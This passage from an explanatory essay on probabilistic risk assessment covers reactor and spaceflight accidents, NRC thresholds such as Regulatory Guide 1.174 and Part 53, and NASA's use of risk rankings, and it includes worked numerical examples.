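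The shortfall also affects the ranking. A factor of five means that underestimating just two contributors left out about four fifths of the reconstructed risk at the time of *Challenger*. A PRA with that error would have given a total five times too low and ranked the two most important contributors far down its list.

Rockets provide more data. Benjamin and colleagues counted failures for 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Of the first five launches of each system that had flown that often, 28% failed, compared with 7% of all launches. The chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights. Some programmes started much worse than others:

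- The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, began with a total risk about ten times their known risk.
- For the American Atlas, which had ten failures in its first 19 flights, the ratio was about three.
- Delta had a ratio of about one, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

Most of these programmes never had a PRA, so the ratios compare early failure rates with later ones. They are a reasonable substitute for comparing predictions with outcomes only if a PRA before the first launch would have captured the risks that remained after years of flying and missed those that engineers had fixed by then.

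Other equipment gave similar results. Early hydro-mechanical devices were up to 12 times as likely to fail as mature ones, and new US Army systems such as helicopters and missiles up to 6 times. Benjamin and colleagues attributed a factor of two in each ratio to better technology, which left ratios of about 6 and 3.

They used this evidence to propose guidelines for new systems, each stated as a margin to add to the calculated risk. The table converts these margins into multipliers for the total.

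| Multiply the PRA's total by | Kind of system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights or similar cycles, with risk no longer falling | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
| 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | Delta's first 75 flights |
| 3 | Moderate time pressure and cost as important as safety, or more pressure and new technology but safety first | Atlas's first 75 flights; the shuttle's, had it started with the improvements made after *Columbia* |
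| 5 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The shuttle's first 75 flights |
| Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology well beyond experience | Molniya/Soyuz's first 75 flights |

If a full-scope PRA estimates a 1 in 500 chance that a rushed new spacecraft will kill its crew, the guidelines suggest planning for about 1 in 100. The multipliers do not apply if analysts knowingly left important hazards out of the PRA, because the estimate would then need a larger correction.

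The general finding that early totals are usually too low is well supported, but the individual multipliers are much less certain. Those above 1 are based mainly on one or two programmes each. The same programmes supplied both the categories and the numbers, so nobody has tested whether the table would predict the shortfall for a system outside it. A single multiplier also corrects only the total and does not help engineers find the contributor they have underrated.

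Benjamin and colleagues also apply their idea to reactors. They count three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years, treating Fukushima as one, which is four times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. The first two, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the study's rate. They attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts had already recognized, and note that one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's one in 20,000. This agreement means little, because the study covered American reactors while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere, and because the match depends on sorting the accidents into recognized and unrecognized risks after they happened.

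### Three Mile Island and the problem of hindsight

Siu and colleagues point out that an accident that follows a PRA's most likely sequence does not prove the PRA right, just as rolling a seven does not prove that two dice are fair. A PRA also lists thousands of sequences, so after almost any accident someone can find one that resembles it. Testing a PRA fairly requires checking how prominent the sequence was in it before the accident, and whether a rival view would have assigned the accident a lower probability.

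The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island meets those conditions better than most. The Reactor Safety Study had ranked small leaks and operator error high, and Lewis and colleagues had pointed this out six months before the accident. If large pipe breaks had mattered most, as the rival view held, such an accident would have been less likely.

Suppose one list assigns 70% of the risk to small leaks and operator error, while another, built around large pipes, assigns them 20%. An accident of that kind is 3.5 times as likely if the first list is right. After one such accident, someone who had thought the two lists equally plausible should give the first a probability of 78%. That is a useful shift, but the same accident would barely help distinguish a list with 70% from one with 50%.

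The ranking's success also depends on how finely it divides accidents. Benjamin and colleagues do not count Three Mile Island as a known risk, because the study's estimate for a failure of emergency cooling left out the poor control room instruments that kept the operators from diagnosing the problem. A manager would have worked on the right problem by following the study's broad categories, but could have missed this cause by relying on its detailed list.

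### Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami caused a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, and tsunami debris damaged the seawater pumps that carried away the reactors' heat. Siu and colleagues note that PRAs after 1975 had already identified station blackout, loss of a plant's final source of cooling water, and internal and external floods as potentially important.

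Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) write in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* that analysts had "generally discounted" external floods, and that many around the world had concentrated on accidents that begin inside the plant. Yet floods had already struck the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and the Madras plant in India in 2004.

Analysts had therefore ranked the consequence, blackout, much more accurately than this particular cause. The cause can matter more to an owner. At the invented reactor, for example, a third diesel generator cuts the frequency of losing all the diesels to a fifth, but one wave could flood all three if they stood at the same height.

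The cause of a blackout also affects the chance of restoring power in time. At the invented reactor, the crew fails to do so in one blackout out of five. At Fukushima, vehicles with mobile generators began to arrive about six hours after the blackout, but workers did not finish the first connection, to a system at unit 2, until the next afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at unit 1 damaged the connection. An estimate of the chance of recovery based on ordinary power cuts would have been far too high.

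This evidence concerns the habits of analysts in many countries, not where tsunamis ranked in a PRA of Fukushima Daiichi. It shows that a common kind of ranking was incomplete, but not how wrong any one plant's figures were. Chance also determined which lesson people learned. Siu and colleagues ask what they would have concluded if the same wave had struck the neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, and a much lower one had reached Daiichi.

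### *Challenger* and the booster joints

*Challenger* is a poor test of a probabilistic ranking, because NASA was not using one. In the 1985 document that Feynman quoted, officials contrasted "numerical probability usage" with the engineering judgement they preferred for crewed flight. NASA did keep a Critical Items List of single failures that could destroy the vehicle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in a history of shuttle risk analysis, describe the process behind this list as static and qualitative, and confined to independent failures of single components. A manager can learn from such a list that a seal is critical, but not whether it is more dangerous than hundreds of other critical items.

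The flight records would have supported a rough ranking, with the boosters' risk well above the engines'. Feynman estimated a combined risk of about 1 in 50 for two carefully built boosters, with unforeseen engine failures adding at least 1 in 500. He made the comparison after a booster had destroyed *Challenger*, but most of the rocket failures he based it on had happened years earlier.

Engineers had also seen the fault on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded or leaked past some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Similarly, if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor,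 even if it is still standing.

Officials treated each safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. They misjudged an absolute probability as well as a ranking, because they had no reliable estimate of how much worse the erosion could get.

### *Columbia* and the tile study

Before the *Columbia* accident, by contrast, analysts had ranked the shuttle's tiles in detail. Thousands of these heat-resistant tiles protected the orbiter as it returned through the atmosphere, and inspecting them between flights took a lot of time. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1994) identified which tiles deserved the most attention.

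They divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for the tiles in each: that a tile would come off because of a debris strike or a weak bond, that its neighbours would follow, that heat would then burn through the skin, and that this would disable a critical system underneath. They combined these to estimate each zone's contribution to the risk of losing the shuttle.

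Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, so the average tile in this group was about 32 times as dangerous as the average tile outside it. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, and a maintenance crew that went by temperature alone would have neglected them. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck advised NASA to check the bonds of the critical tiles and to reinforce the insulation on the external tank and boosters, because insulation could come loose at launch and hit those tiles. They calculated that such measures could cut the chance of an accident caused by the tiles by about 70%.

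In 2003 a piece of foam insulation from the external tank struck *Columbia* during launch. Benjamin and colleagues recount that the foam punctured the front edge of a wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon rather than tiles, and that hot gas entered through the hole during reentry, destroying the shuttle.

Nine years before the accident, the study had identified the source of the debris and recommended working on it. That advice was sound even if the probabilities behind it were badly wrong. But the accident did not test the study's central result, the ranking of tiles, because the foam hit a part outside the ranking. Perfect inspection of every critical tile would not have prevented the loss of *Columbia*, though stopping the foam from coming off might have.

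Stopping the foam loss would have been difficult. In findings reproduced in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, the accident board found that NASA did not fully understand why larger areas of foam came off on almost all flights, and had no qualified way to examine installed foam before launch without damaging it. Benjamin and colleagues add that nobody had adequately validated the models of foam damage to the wing's edge across the full range of flight conditions. Even an analyst who had listed the wing panels would have had little basis for ranking them.

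The *Challenger*, *Columbia* and Fukushima accidents followed milder failures of the same kind, in which seals eroded, foam broke off and plants flooded. These partial failures were far more common than accidents, so they offered more evidence about which risks to rank first. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program uses such evidence systematically, running real operating events through PRA models to estimate how close they came to core damage. The results still depend on those models, but analysts can revise a ranking after a near miss without waiting for a disaster.

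## Absolute figures in nuclear regulation

In 1979 the NRC told its staff to be wary of absolute figures, but it has since based many decisions on them. A ranking can show which hazard to tackle first, but not whether a plant is safe enough to run or whether an upgrade is worth its cost. The agency has usually hedged by treating the absolute figure as one consideration among several. Siu and colleagues quote a 1999 staff paper that called absolute risk estimates an important measure of safety, but too narrow to determine whether the public has the "adequate protection" that the law requires.

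### The safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy on acceptable risk from nuclear power. Its general goals are that a plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and that the risk to society should be no greater than the risk from other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death that Americans generally face. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

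At the time, an American's chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first objective was 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The chance of dying of cancer was about 1 in 500 a year, so the second was 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The 0.1% rule uses the PRA's result as an absolute figure, although it resembles a relative standard. The result is compared with death statistics rather than with another PRA result, so an error in the PRA does not cancel out.

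Checking a plant directly against these objectives requires a Level 3 PRA, the most uncertain kind, so the NRC uses two substitutes that are easier to calculate. Core damage frequency represents the cancer risk, and large early release frequency represents the risk of prompt death. The latter is the estimated frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave. The usual benchmarks are 10⁻⁴ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ a year for large early releases.

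Multiplying a benchmark accident frequency by a neighbour's chance of dying from each accident gives the yearly risk that the objective limits. With core damage once in 10,000 years, a neighbour's cancer risk reaches 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year only if each accident gives that neighbour a 2% chance of fatal cancer. NRC analysts later used a pessimistic estimate of 0.4%, which leaves a fivefold margin. For large early releases, the corresponding limit is a 5% chance of prompt death, and their pessimistic estimate was 3%, which leaves a much smaller margin of about 1.7.

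In the estimates that Siu and colleagues collected, the median American plant has a core damage frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, half the benchmark. That factor of two is smaller than the uncertainty in most PRAs. But the goals are not legal limits, and a plant that missed one would not automatically have to close. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Treatment of Uncertainties Versus Point Values in the PRA-Related Decisionmaking Process* (1997) reports that the commissioners adopted mean values for checking the objectives but clearly did not intend just to compare two numbers.

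### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The most influential numerical criteria cover changes to existing plants. In 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, for owners who use a PRA to support a request to change the terms of their licence.

The owner starts with the plant's baseline core damage frequency, which should cover fires, earthquakes and periods of shutdown as well as faults inside the plant. The owner then changes the model to represent the proposal, such as a longer interval between tests, and calculates the change in that frequency. The guide's chart has the baseline on the horizontal axis and the increase on the vertical axis, and the proposal is a point in one of three regions.

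| Region | Increase in core damage frequency per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Normally does not consider it |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it if the baseline is below 10⁻⁴ |
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it at almost any baseline, but looks for ways to reduce a baseline well above 10⁻⁴ |

A second chart applies the same scheme to large early releases, with every figure ten times lower. Both charts use mean values. Their shading darkens towards the boundaries to show that the boundaries are approximate. A proposal near a boundary gets a closer review.

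Keeping the increase in risk small is only one of the guide's five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption, and preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins. The owner must then monitor the plant to check that equipment performs as the analysis assumed. The regulator can therefore reject a proposal that adds very little calculated risk if it removes one of the plant's layers of protection.

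The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had complained in 1991 about the staff's reliance on totals, found this treatment of uncertainty consistent with its own advice. In its 1997 letter, the committee also proposed a different test of whether a PRA is good enough. It said regulators should ask how confident they are that using the PRA's results would improve on the existing rules, since those rules also have uncertainties that nobody has calculated.

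### One change at the invented reactor

Suppose the owner of the invented three-sequence reactor wants to test its diesel generators less often, which would raise each generator's chance of failing to start from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100. The probability that both fail independently becomes 0.0009. Adding the unchanged 0.0006 for common-cause failures gives 0.0015. The blackout sequence now has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.0015 × 0.2 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the total for all three sequences rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The increase of 5 × 10⁻⁶ puts the proposal in Region II, so the NRC would consider it.

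Omitting a flood like the one in the earlier example would not change the conclusion, since the true baseline would still be below 10⁻⁴. But if blackouts are five times as common as the records indicate, the increase is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the proposal belongs in Region I.

The decision could also depend on whether the owner reports the median or the mean. If 5 × 10⁻⁶ is the median of a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is again in Region I, so the owner would pass only by reporting the median.

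The NRC could still refuse the proposal or attach conditions. It might ask whether less frequent testing would let contaminated fuel go unnoticed, which would raise the chance of losing both diesels at once. If monitoring showed that the diesels failed more than 3 times in 100, the owner could return to the old schedule.

Similar arithmetic can set deadlines for repairs. A licence normally limits how long important equipment may be out of service before the reactor must shut down, and engineers originally chose most of these limits by judgement. *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson, 2016) describes a method that replaces them with a risk budget. The plant uses up the budget at a rate that depends on what is broken, and must shut down when the budget runs out or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

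With one diesel generator out for maintenance, the hypothetical reactor's core damage frequency is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year above normal. At that rate, it reaches the usual limit of 10⁻⁵ on added core damage probability in about 19 days. If the true increase is five times higher, the mechanics should have less than four days. They could use a ranking to decide which machine to repair first, but setting the deadline requires an absolute figure.

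Kee and Johnson thought the NRC accepted PRA more readily here because the old limits had little quantitative basis. In equipment design, where engineers already had tests and standards, they found the agency more interested in accident scenarios the designers had missed than in the scenarios' frequencies. They also found only two forced shutdowns since 2006 that the new method would have prevented, while a site with two reactors spent about $1 million a year maintaining its PRA.

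### Indian Point

The first big test of absolute figures in an NRC proceeding concerned the two reactors at Indian Point, about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan. In 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the agency to shut them down because so many people lived nearby. A licensing board held hearings and reported in 1983, and the commissioners decided the case in 1985.

The owners had paid for a full PRA. Its first estimates of core melt frequency were several in 10,000 a year for unit 2 and roughly one or two in 10,000 for unit 3. Unit 2 would have failed the benchmark of 10⁻⁴ a year that the NRC later used. But the dispute was about harm to the public, which also depends on how often a core melt leads to a large release and how many people are in the path of that release.

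A comparison by an NRC task force in 1980 had already influenced the case. The task force judged that the dense population made the site much riskier than an average one, that the reactors' design made them much safer than average, and that these differences roughly offset each other. But population and engineering are unlike things, so errors in estimating their effects need not cancel.

Siu and colleagues report that the commissioners used the owners' PRAs when they decided to let both reactors keep running. Unit 2 closed in 2020 and unit 3 in 2021, both without core damage. That record is weak evidence about the estimates, because core damage is too rare for one plant's history to test its estimated total.

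### Paying for safety upgrades

The NRC's backfit rule generally allows a new requirement on existing plants only if it would substantially improve safety and its benefit would justify its cost. The cost test does not apply to requirements necessary for adequate protection. To apply the test, analysts estimate how much a requirement would reduce the frequency of accidents or the harm they do, convert the avoided radiation dose and property damage into money, and compare the total with the requirement's cost. A PRA that gets every ranking right but understates the total risk by a factor of ten will understate the benefit by about the same factor.

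The agency has used PRA results both to add requirements and to remove them. According to Siu and colleagues, findings about station blackouts led to a 1988 rule requiring every plant to be able to cool its core for a set time without alternating-current power. The agency also relaxed requirements for controlling flammable gas at some types of plant, because PRAs showed that the measures would not work in the accidents that mattered most.

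The hardest case came after the Fukushima accident. Thirty-one American reactors had containment buildings of the two types most similar to those at Fukushima Daiichi. In a severe accident, operators may have to vent gas from such a building to stop it from bursting, and a filter on the vent would trap much of the radioactive material. Many European reactors already had these filters. In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended requiring them on the 31 American reactors, at an estimated $15 million per reactor.

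The staff's calculation used a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the calculated benefits did not cover the cost. A simplified version shows why. A reactor with 25 years left to run has a 0.05% chance of core damage in that time, so a $15 million filter breaks even only if it would prevent $30 billion of harm in an accident. At the world's historical average of 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, it would need to prevent only $1.5 billion. The break-even figure therefore differs twentyfold depending on whether world data apply to American plants, which is disputed.

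The staff recommended filters anyway, citing defence in depth and uncertainty about severe accidents. In March 2013 the commissioners instead ordered vents that would work during a severe accident, without requiring filters, and asked for more analysis. That analysis put the risk of fatal cancer far below the 1986 objective, and in 2015 the commissioners ended work on a filter rule.

The low estimate strongly influenced that outcome, although the commissioners could have given more weight to the staff's other arguments. No later accident has tested the decision.

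### Colours for inspection findings

Since 2000 the NRC has given its inspectors' findings a colour. For faults that affect the risk of core damage, the colour depends mainly on the calculated increase in core damage frequency.

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ |

A green finding leads to little beyond routine inspection, while the other colours bring progressively more agency attention. A plant's owner therefore has a strong interest in which side of a colour threshold a number falls on.

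Suppose inspectors find that one of the invented reactor's diesels had been unable to start for ten days. If the fault could have affected only that diesel, the reactor's core damage frequency was about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year above normal during those days. Averaged over a year, the increase is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the finding is white. If the cause might also have disabled the other diesel, the increase is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the finding is yellow. The inspectors and the owner could therefore agree on every fact about the broken diesel but disagree about the colour, because they made different assumptions about whether the same cause might have disabled the working one.

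The method still has an advantage over judging each fault by judgment alone, because it gives the same weight to a broken pump at one plant and a missed fire patrol at another if they add the same amount of risk. Siu and colleagues add that the NRC uses a related figure, the probability of core damage given what went wrong, to help decide how large a team to send after an incident. If this figure is wrong by a factor of three, the NRC might send too many inspectors, which is a much less serious mistake than wrongly letting a damaged reactor run.

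### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC had to decide how long the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio could run before an inspection. Inspectors had found cracks at other plants in the metal nozzles through which control rods enter a reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out of the vessel's lid and leave a hole in the cooling system. The agency wanted the nozzles at the most susceptible plants inspected by the end of the year, and its staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. They agreed that the plant would shut down for the inspection on 16 February 2002.

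The staff's risk estimate implied that the suspected cracks added about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, or an added probability of about 7 in a million over the seven weeks of delay. The annual figure was five times the maximum increase that Regulatory Guide 1.174 normally allows, although the NRC had designed that guide for licence changes rather than short delays.

After the shutdown, workers found that boric acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC rated the finding red. A later analysis in the agency's precursor programme estimated the probability of core damage during the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, more than a hundred times what the staff's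 earlier rate implied.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the decision in 2004. It concluded that the risk estimate was flawed and too low, but still exceeded the risk that the regulator generally accepted.

The PRA estimate for Davis-Besse was wrong by a factor of a hundred because it did not include the corrosion. Even so, an official who had applied the ordinary threshold to that estimate would have shut the plant in December, which was the safer decision. The case is usually cited as a reason for regulators to distrust a PRA's total, but here they went wrong by weighing the estimate against other considerations, a flexibility that normally protects against errors in the estimate.

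According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC responded to the audit with a procedure for documenting urgent decisions of this kind. Staff must record which factors drove the decision and how they dealt with the uncertainties. The procedure makes it harder to disregard a number without giving a reason, but it does not make the number more accurate.

### For and against thresholds

The main argument for a threshold is consistency. Without one, two owners with the same problem may get different answers depending on who reviews their cases. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, describes the early practice of licensing reactors case by case as flexible but unpredictable. The Congressional Budget Office blamed changing requirements for much of the delay in building reactors in the 1970s.

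A threshold also gives plant owners a point at which to stop spending more on safety. Engineers can always suggest another pump or barrier, and a ranking always has something at the top, however small the total risk. Owners can use the 1986 goals to judge when the remaining risk is small enough that the money would do more good elsewhere. A threshold can also protect the public by giving regulators a reason to refuse a cheap change that adds too much risk.

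The main objection is that analysts can refine a model until it passes. Lochbaum accused the Tennessee Valley Authority of doing this at Watts Bar, and Youngblood and Dezfuli warned that analysts tend to stop when the answer looks good enough. This can cause bias even when everyone is honest. Suppose a proposed change would really increase core damage frequency by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The PRA gives the same figure, but only because it overstates one sequence by 4 × 10⁻⁶ and understates another by the same amount. The owner looks for excessive pessimism and corrects the overstatement. The new figure is 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the limit, so the owner stops looking. The correction was valid, but the total is now less accurate because the understatement remains.

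Refining a model is also often justified. Kee and Johnson report a consensus in the industry that fire PRAs substantially overestimate the risk because official guidance requires pessimistic assumptions. An owner whose plant fails a threshold for that reason ought to be able to correct the model. To keep the correction fair, a reviewer can look for errors that understate the risk as well as errors that overstate it, and pay most attention to results that only just meet the threshold.

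### Part 53 and a number in law

The safety goals are a policy and Regulatory Guide 1.174 is guidance, so neither sets a legal limit on a plant's calculated risk. The NRC considered setting one for new reactors when it wrote Part 53 of its regulations, an optional alternative to the older licensing rules. Congress had told the agency in 2019 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. White recounts that drafts from 2020 onwards would have required applicants to show that their plants met the 1986 health objectives. In March 2023 the staff sent such a draft to the commissioners, who rejected the requirement.

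*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported the finished rule in March 2026. The rule took effect on 29 April. Its section *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR, 2026) requires applicants to use comprehensive risk metrics, meaning measures of a plant's overall risk. The results must satisfy objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", but the section gives no figure.

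Part 53 has a numerical criterion for accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a person at the edge of the exclusion area around the plant must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours. The analyst assumes that the accident happens and calculates the dose, so the result does not depend on the total accident frequency. The NRC says the figure is a design tool, not an acceptable dose for the public.

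*NRC Response to Public Comments* (NRC, 2026) records the arguments over a risk limit. One commenter wanted the health objectives in the rule, arguing that human health should come before efficiency. Another asked for a set of numbers to use in calculations. A third argued that without a stated limit, the NRC could hold similar applicants to different standards, and each applicant would have to invent the kind of measure that it had taken the NRC years to develop.

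Other commenters objected to numerical criteria. One wrote that very low frequencies cannot be verified because they lie outside human experience. Another objected to the phrase "risk performance objective", arguing that people can measure performance but can only calculate risk. The NRC answered that an objective can apply to a calculated result as well as a measured one. It also pointed out that core damage may have no useful meaning for some designs, such as molten salt reactors, whose fuel can be liquid in normal operation.

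White also objects that writing the health objectives into law would in effect require applicants to produce a detailed PRA, even if a simpler method could show that their reactor was safe. A very small reactor might be unable to release enough radioactive material to harm anyone outside the fence. Its designer could show this by assuming the worst possible release, without estimating how likely it was. The final rule accepts systematic methods of evaluating risk other than PRA.

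The NRC held that "no single regulatory requirement" determines whether a plant is safe enough. It accepts the 1986 objectives as one way to comply and lets applicants propose others. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, replied in *Part 53* that most applicants will choose the established benchmarks to avoid regulatory trouble, creating an implicit standard without the clarity of an explicit one. Applicants do seem likely to choose those benchmarks, since anyone who proposes a new measure must defend both the measure and the reactor. In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide on acceptable measures and objectives, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (NRC, 2026), and took comments on it until 21 September.

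### The changes under Executive Order 14300

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, while the NRC staff were finishing Part 53. The order directed the NRC to revise all its regulations and called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on credible and realistic risks.

The agency's main response was a 553-page proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which Patel (2026) reported at the start of July in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposed regulations would define two classes of event, those within a plant's design basis and those beyond it. Each class would have a different depth of analysis. Once again, the numerical thresholds for sorting events into these classes would be in guidance, in this case a draft guide, rather than in the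 regulations.

Owners may make changes without asking the NRC first only if, among other conditions, a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or an equipment malfunction. The proposal would also let them use quantitative risk results to show this. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, by contrast, agency staff examine an owner's estimate before the change takes place. Under the proposal, an owner who had refined a model until it passed might not face an outside reviewer until a later inspection.

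In September the agency proposed a second large set of changes. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists among them a more risk-informed approach to earthquake design and a new procedure for imposing requirements on existing plants. In October the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The rule lets applicants use test data from reactors sponsored by the Departments of Energy and War (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026), but it sets no limit on risk.

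If the July proposal becomes final, its most demanding use of absolute figures will be sorting events by frequency. An analyst who underestimates a frequency at that step may put a hazard in a class that gets less study, which makes the mistake harder to find than in an ordinary PRA, where the event stays in the model and a reviewer can see it. Earthquakes and floods are most exposed to this problem because the most severe ones typically occur at intervals longer than the records cover.

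## Absolute figures in spaceflight and aviation

While nuclear regulators argued about how far to trust the overall probability from a PRA, NASA avoided such figures for some two decades. NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* traces this to the start of the Apollo programme, when estimates of the chance of a successful round trip to the Moon were "disappointingly low (and suspect)". The agency turned instead to hazard analysis and to failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the consequences. It used both qualitatively.

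### What Apollo's analysts estimated

The numbers usually given with this story are less secure than its outline. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) quotes an estimate that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely. Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, also quotes a NASA analysis that put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", and an administrator who feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm". These quotations are second-hand and come without the assumptions behind the figures. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, since a mission can fail without killing anyone, as Apollo 13 did.

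If the figures are genuine, they were badly wrong for the spacecraft that flew. Apollo attempted seven Moon landings and succeeded in six. With a 5% chance of success each time, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. All nine crews that flew to the Moon came home, although three astronauts had died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967. But nine safe returns are too few to show that Apollo was safe. They rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk of losing the crew above about 28% per flight, whereas NASA's target was 1 in 1,000.

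According to NASA's guide, the agency returned to these methods when they had become more rigorous and repeatable. Jones says NASA had abandoned them to avoid alarming the public. Both could be true. When NASA rejected the total, it also gave up the ranking that the same calculation could have provided.

*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* (Jones, 2018) calls that decision the ultimate cause of both shuttle disasters, because engineers then designed the shuttle without risk analysis. They put the crew beside the boosters, with no means of escape during launch. A calculation might have exposed the danger, but NASA might not have acted on it, since it kept flying the shuttle after an outside estimate in 1983 put the risk at 1 in 35.

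NASA took up PRA again after the *Challenger* accident. According to Safie, Stutts and Huang's *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2015), the agency has since used it to find the scenarios that contribute most to risk and to support decisions about safety upgrades.

### Choosing a rocket in 2005

In 2005 NASA had to choose a rocket to carry astronauts after the shuttle's retirement. Its Exploration Systems Architecture Study compared designs built from shuttle parts with versions of two existing rockets, the Atlas V and Delta IV. The study's chapter *Launch Vehicles and Earth Departure Stages* gives the main candidates' estimated risks per launch. Development costs are relative to the winning design's.

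| Rocket | Chance of losing the crew | Chance of losing the mission | Development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-segment shuttle booster, one shuttle main engine above (chosen) | 1 in 2,021 | 1 in 460 | 1.00 |
| Five-segment booster, one J-2S engine above | 1 in 1,918 | 1 in 433 | 1.30 |
| Five-segment booster, four new LR-85 engines above | 1 in 1,429 | 1 in 182 | 1.39 |
| Delta IV with new upper stage | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 172 | 1.03 |
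| Atlas V with new upper stage | 1 in 957 | 1 in 149 | 1.18 |
| Atlas Phase 2 | 1 in 939 | 1 in 134 | 1.73 |
| Atlas Phase X | 1 in 614 | 1 in 79 | 2.36 |

NASA could choose a design from the relative rankings alone because the winner had the lowest risk and the lowest development cost, and the team thought it was the most likely to be ready by 2011. If the safest rocket had cost twice as much as the next safest, NASA would have had to ask how many lives the extra money might save, which would have depended on the absolute probabilities.

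Another chapter, NASA's *Risk and Reliability*, does not claim that its estimates are exact and says that the analysts were looking for "differences that make a difference". They applied one method to more than 30 rocket concepts and rated the liquid-fuel engines against the shuttle's main engine. Many of the errors should therefore be shared across the concepts, which makes the ranking more reliable than the absolute figures.

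NASA expressed uncertainty as the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, which was 1.8 for the shuttle booster and 2.6 for the shuttle engine. A rough calculation can assume a ratio of 2.6 for each whole rocket and lognormal distributions. If the errors were independent, there was a 23% chance that the Delta IV was safer than the winner. With a correlation of 0.9, that chance falls to 1%, but the second-placed design still had a 42% chance of being safer than the winner, so the four-digit odds could not establish which of the two was safer.

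Some errors would have affected one kind of rocket more than another. The study estimated that 23% of the chosen rocket's failures would kill the crew, against 16% for the Delta IV. If the true share for the chosen rocket was 46%, its risk was about 1 in 1,010 and the Delta IV was safer. A 2009 Air Force safety analysis gave a reason to worry that the 23% estimate was too low. It concluded that burning propellant would melt the escaping capsule's parachutes if the solid booster broke up between about 30 and 60 seconds after launch. NASA disputed the analysis. The agency cancelled the rocket, by then called Ares I, before it carried a crew, so flight records cannot show what share of its failures would have been fatal.

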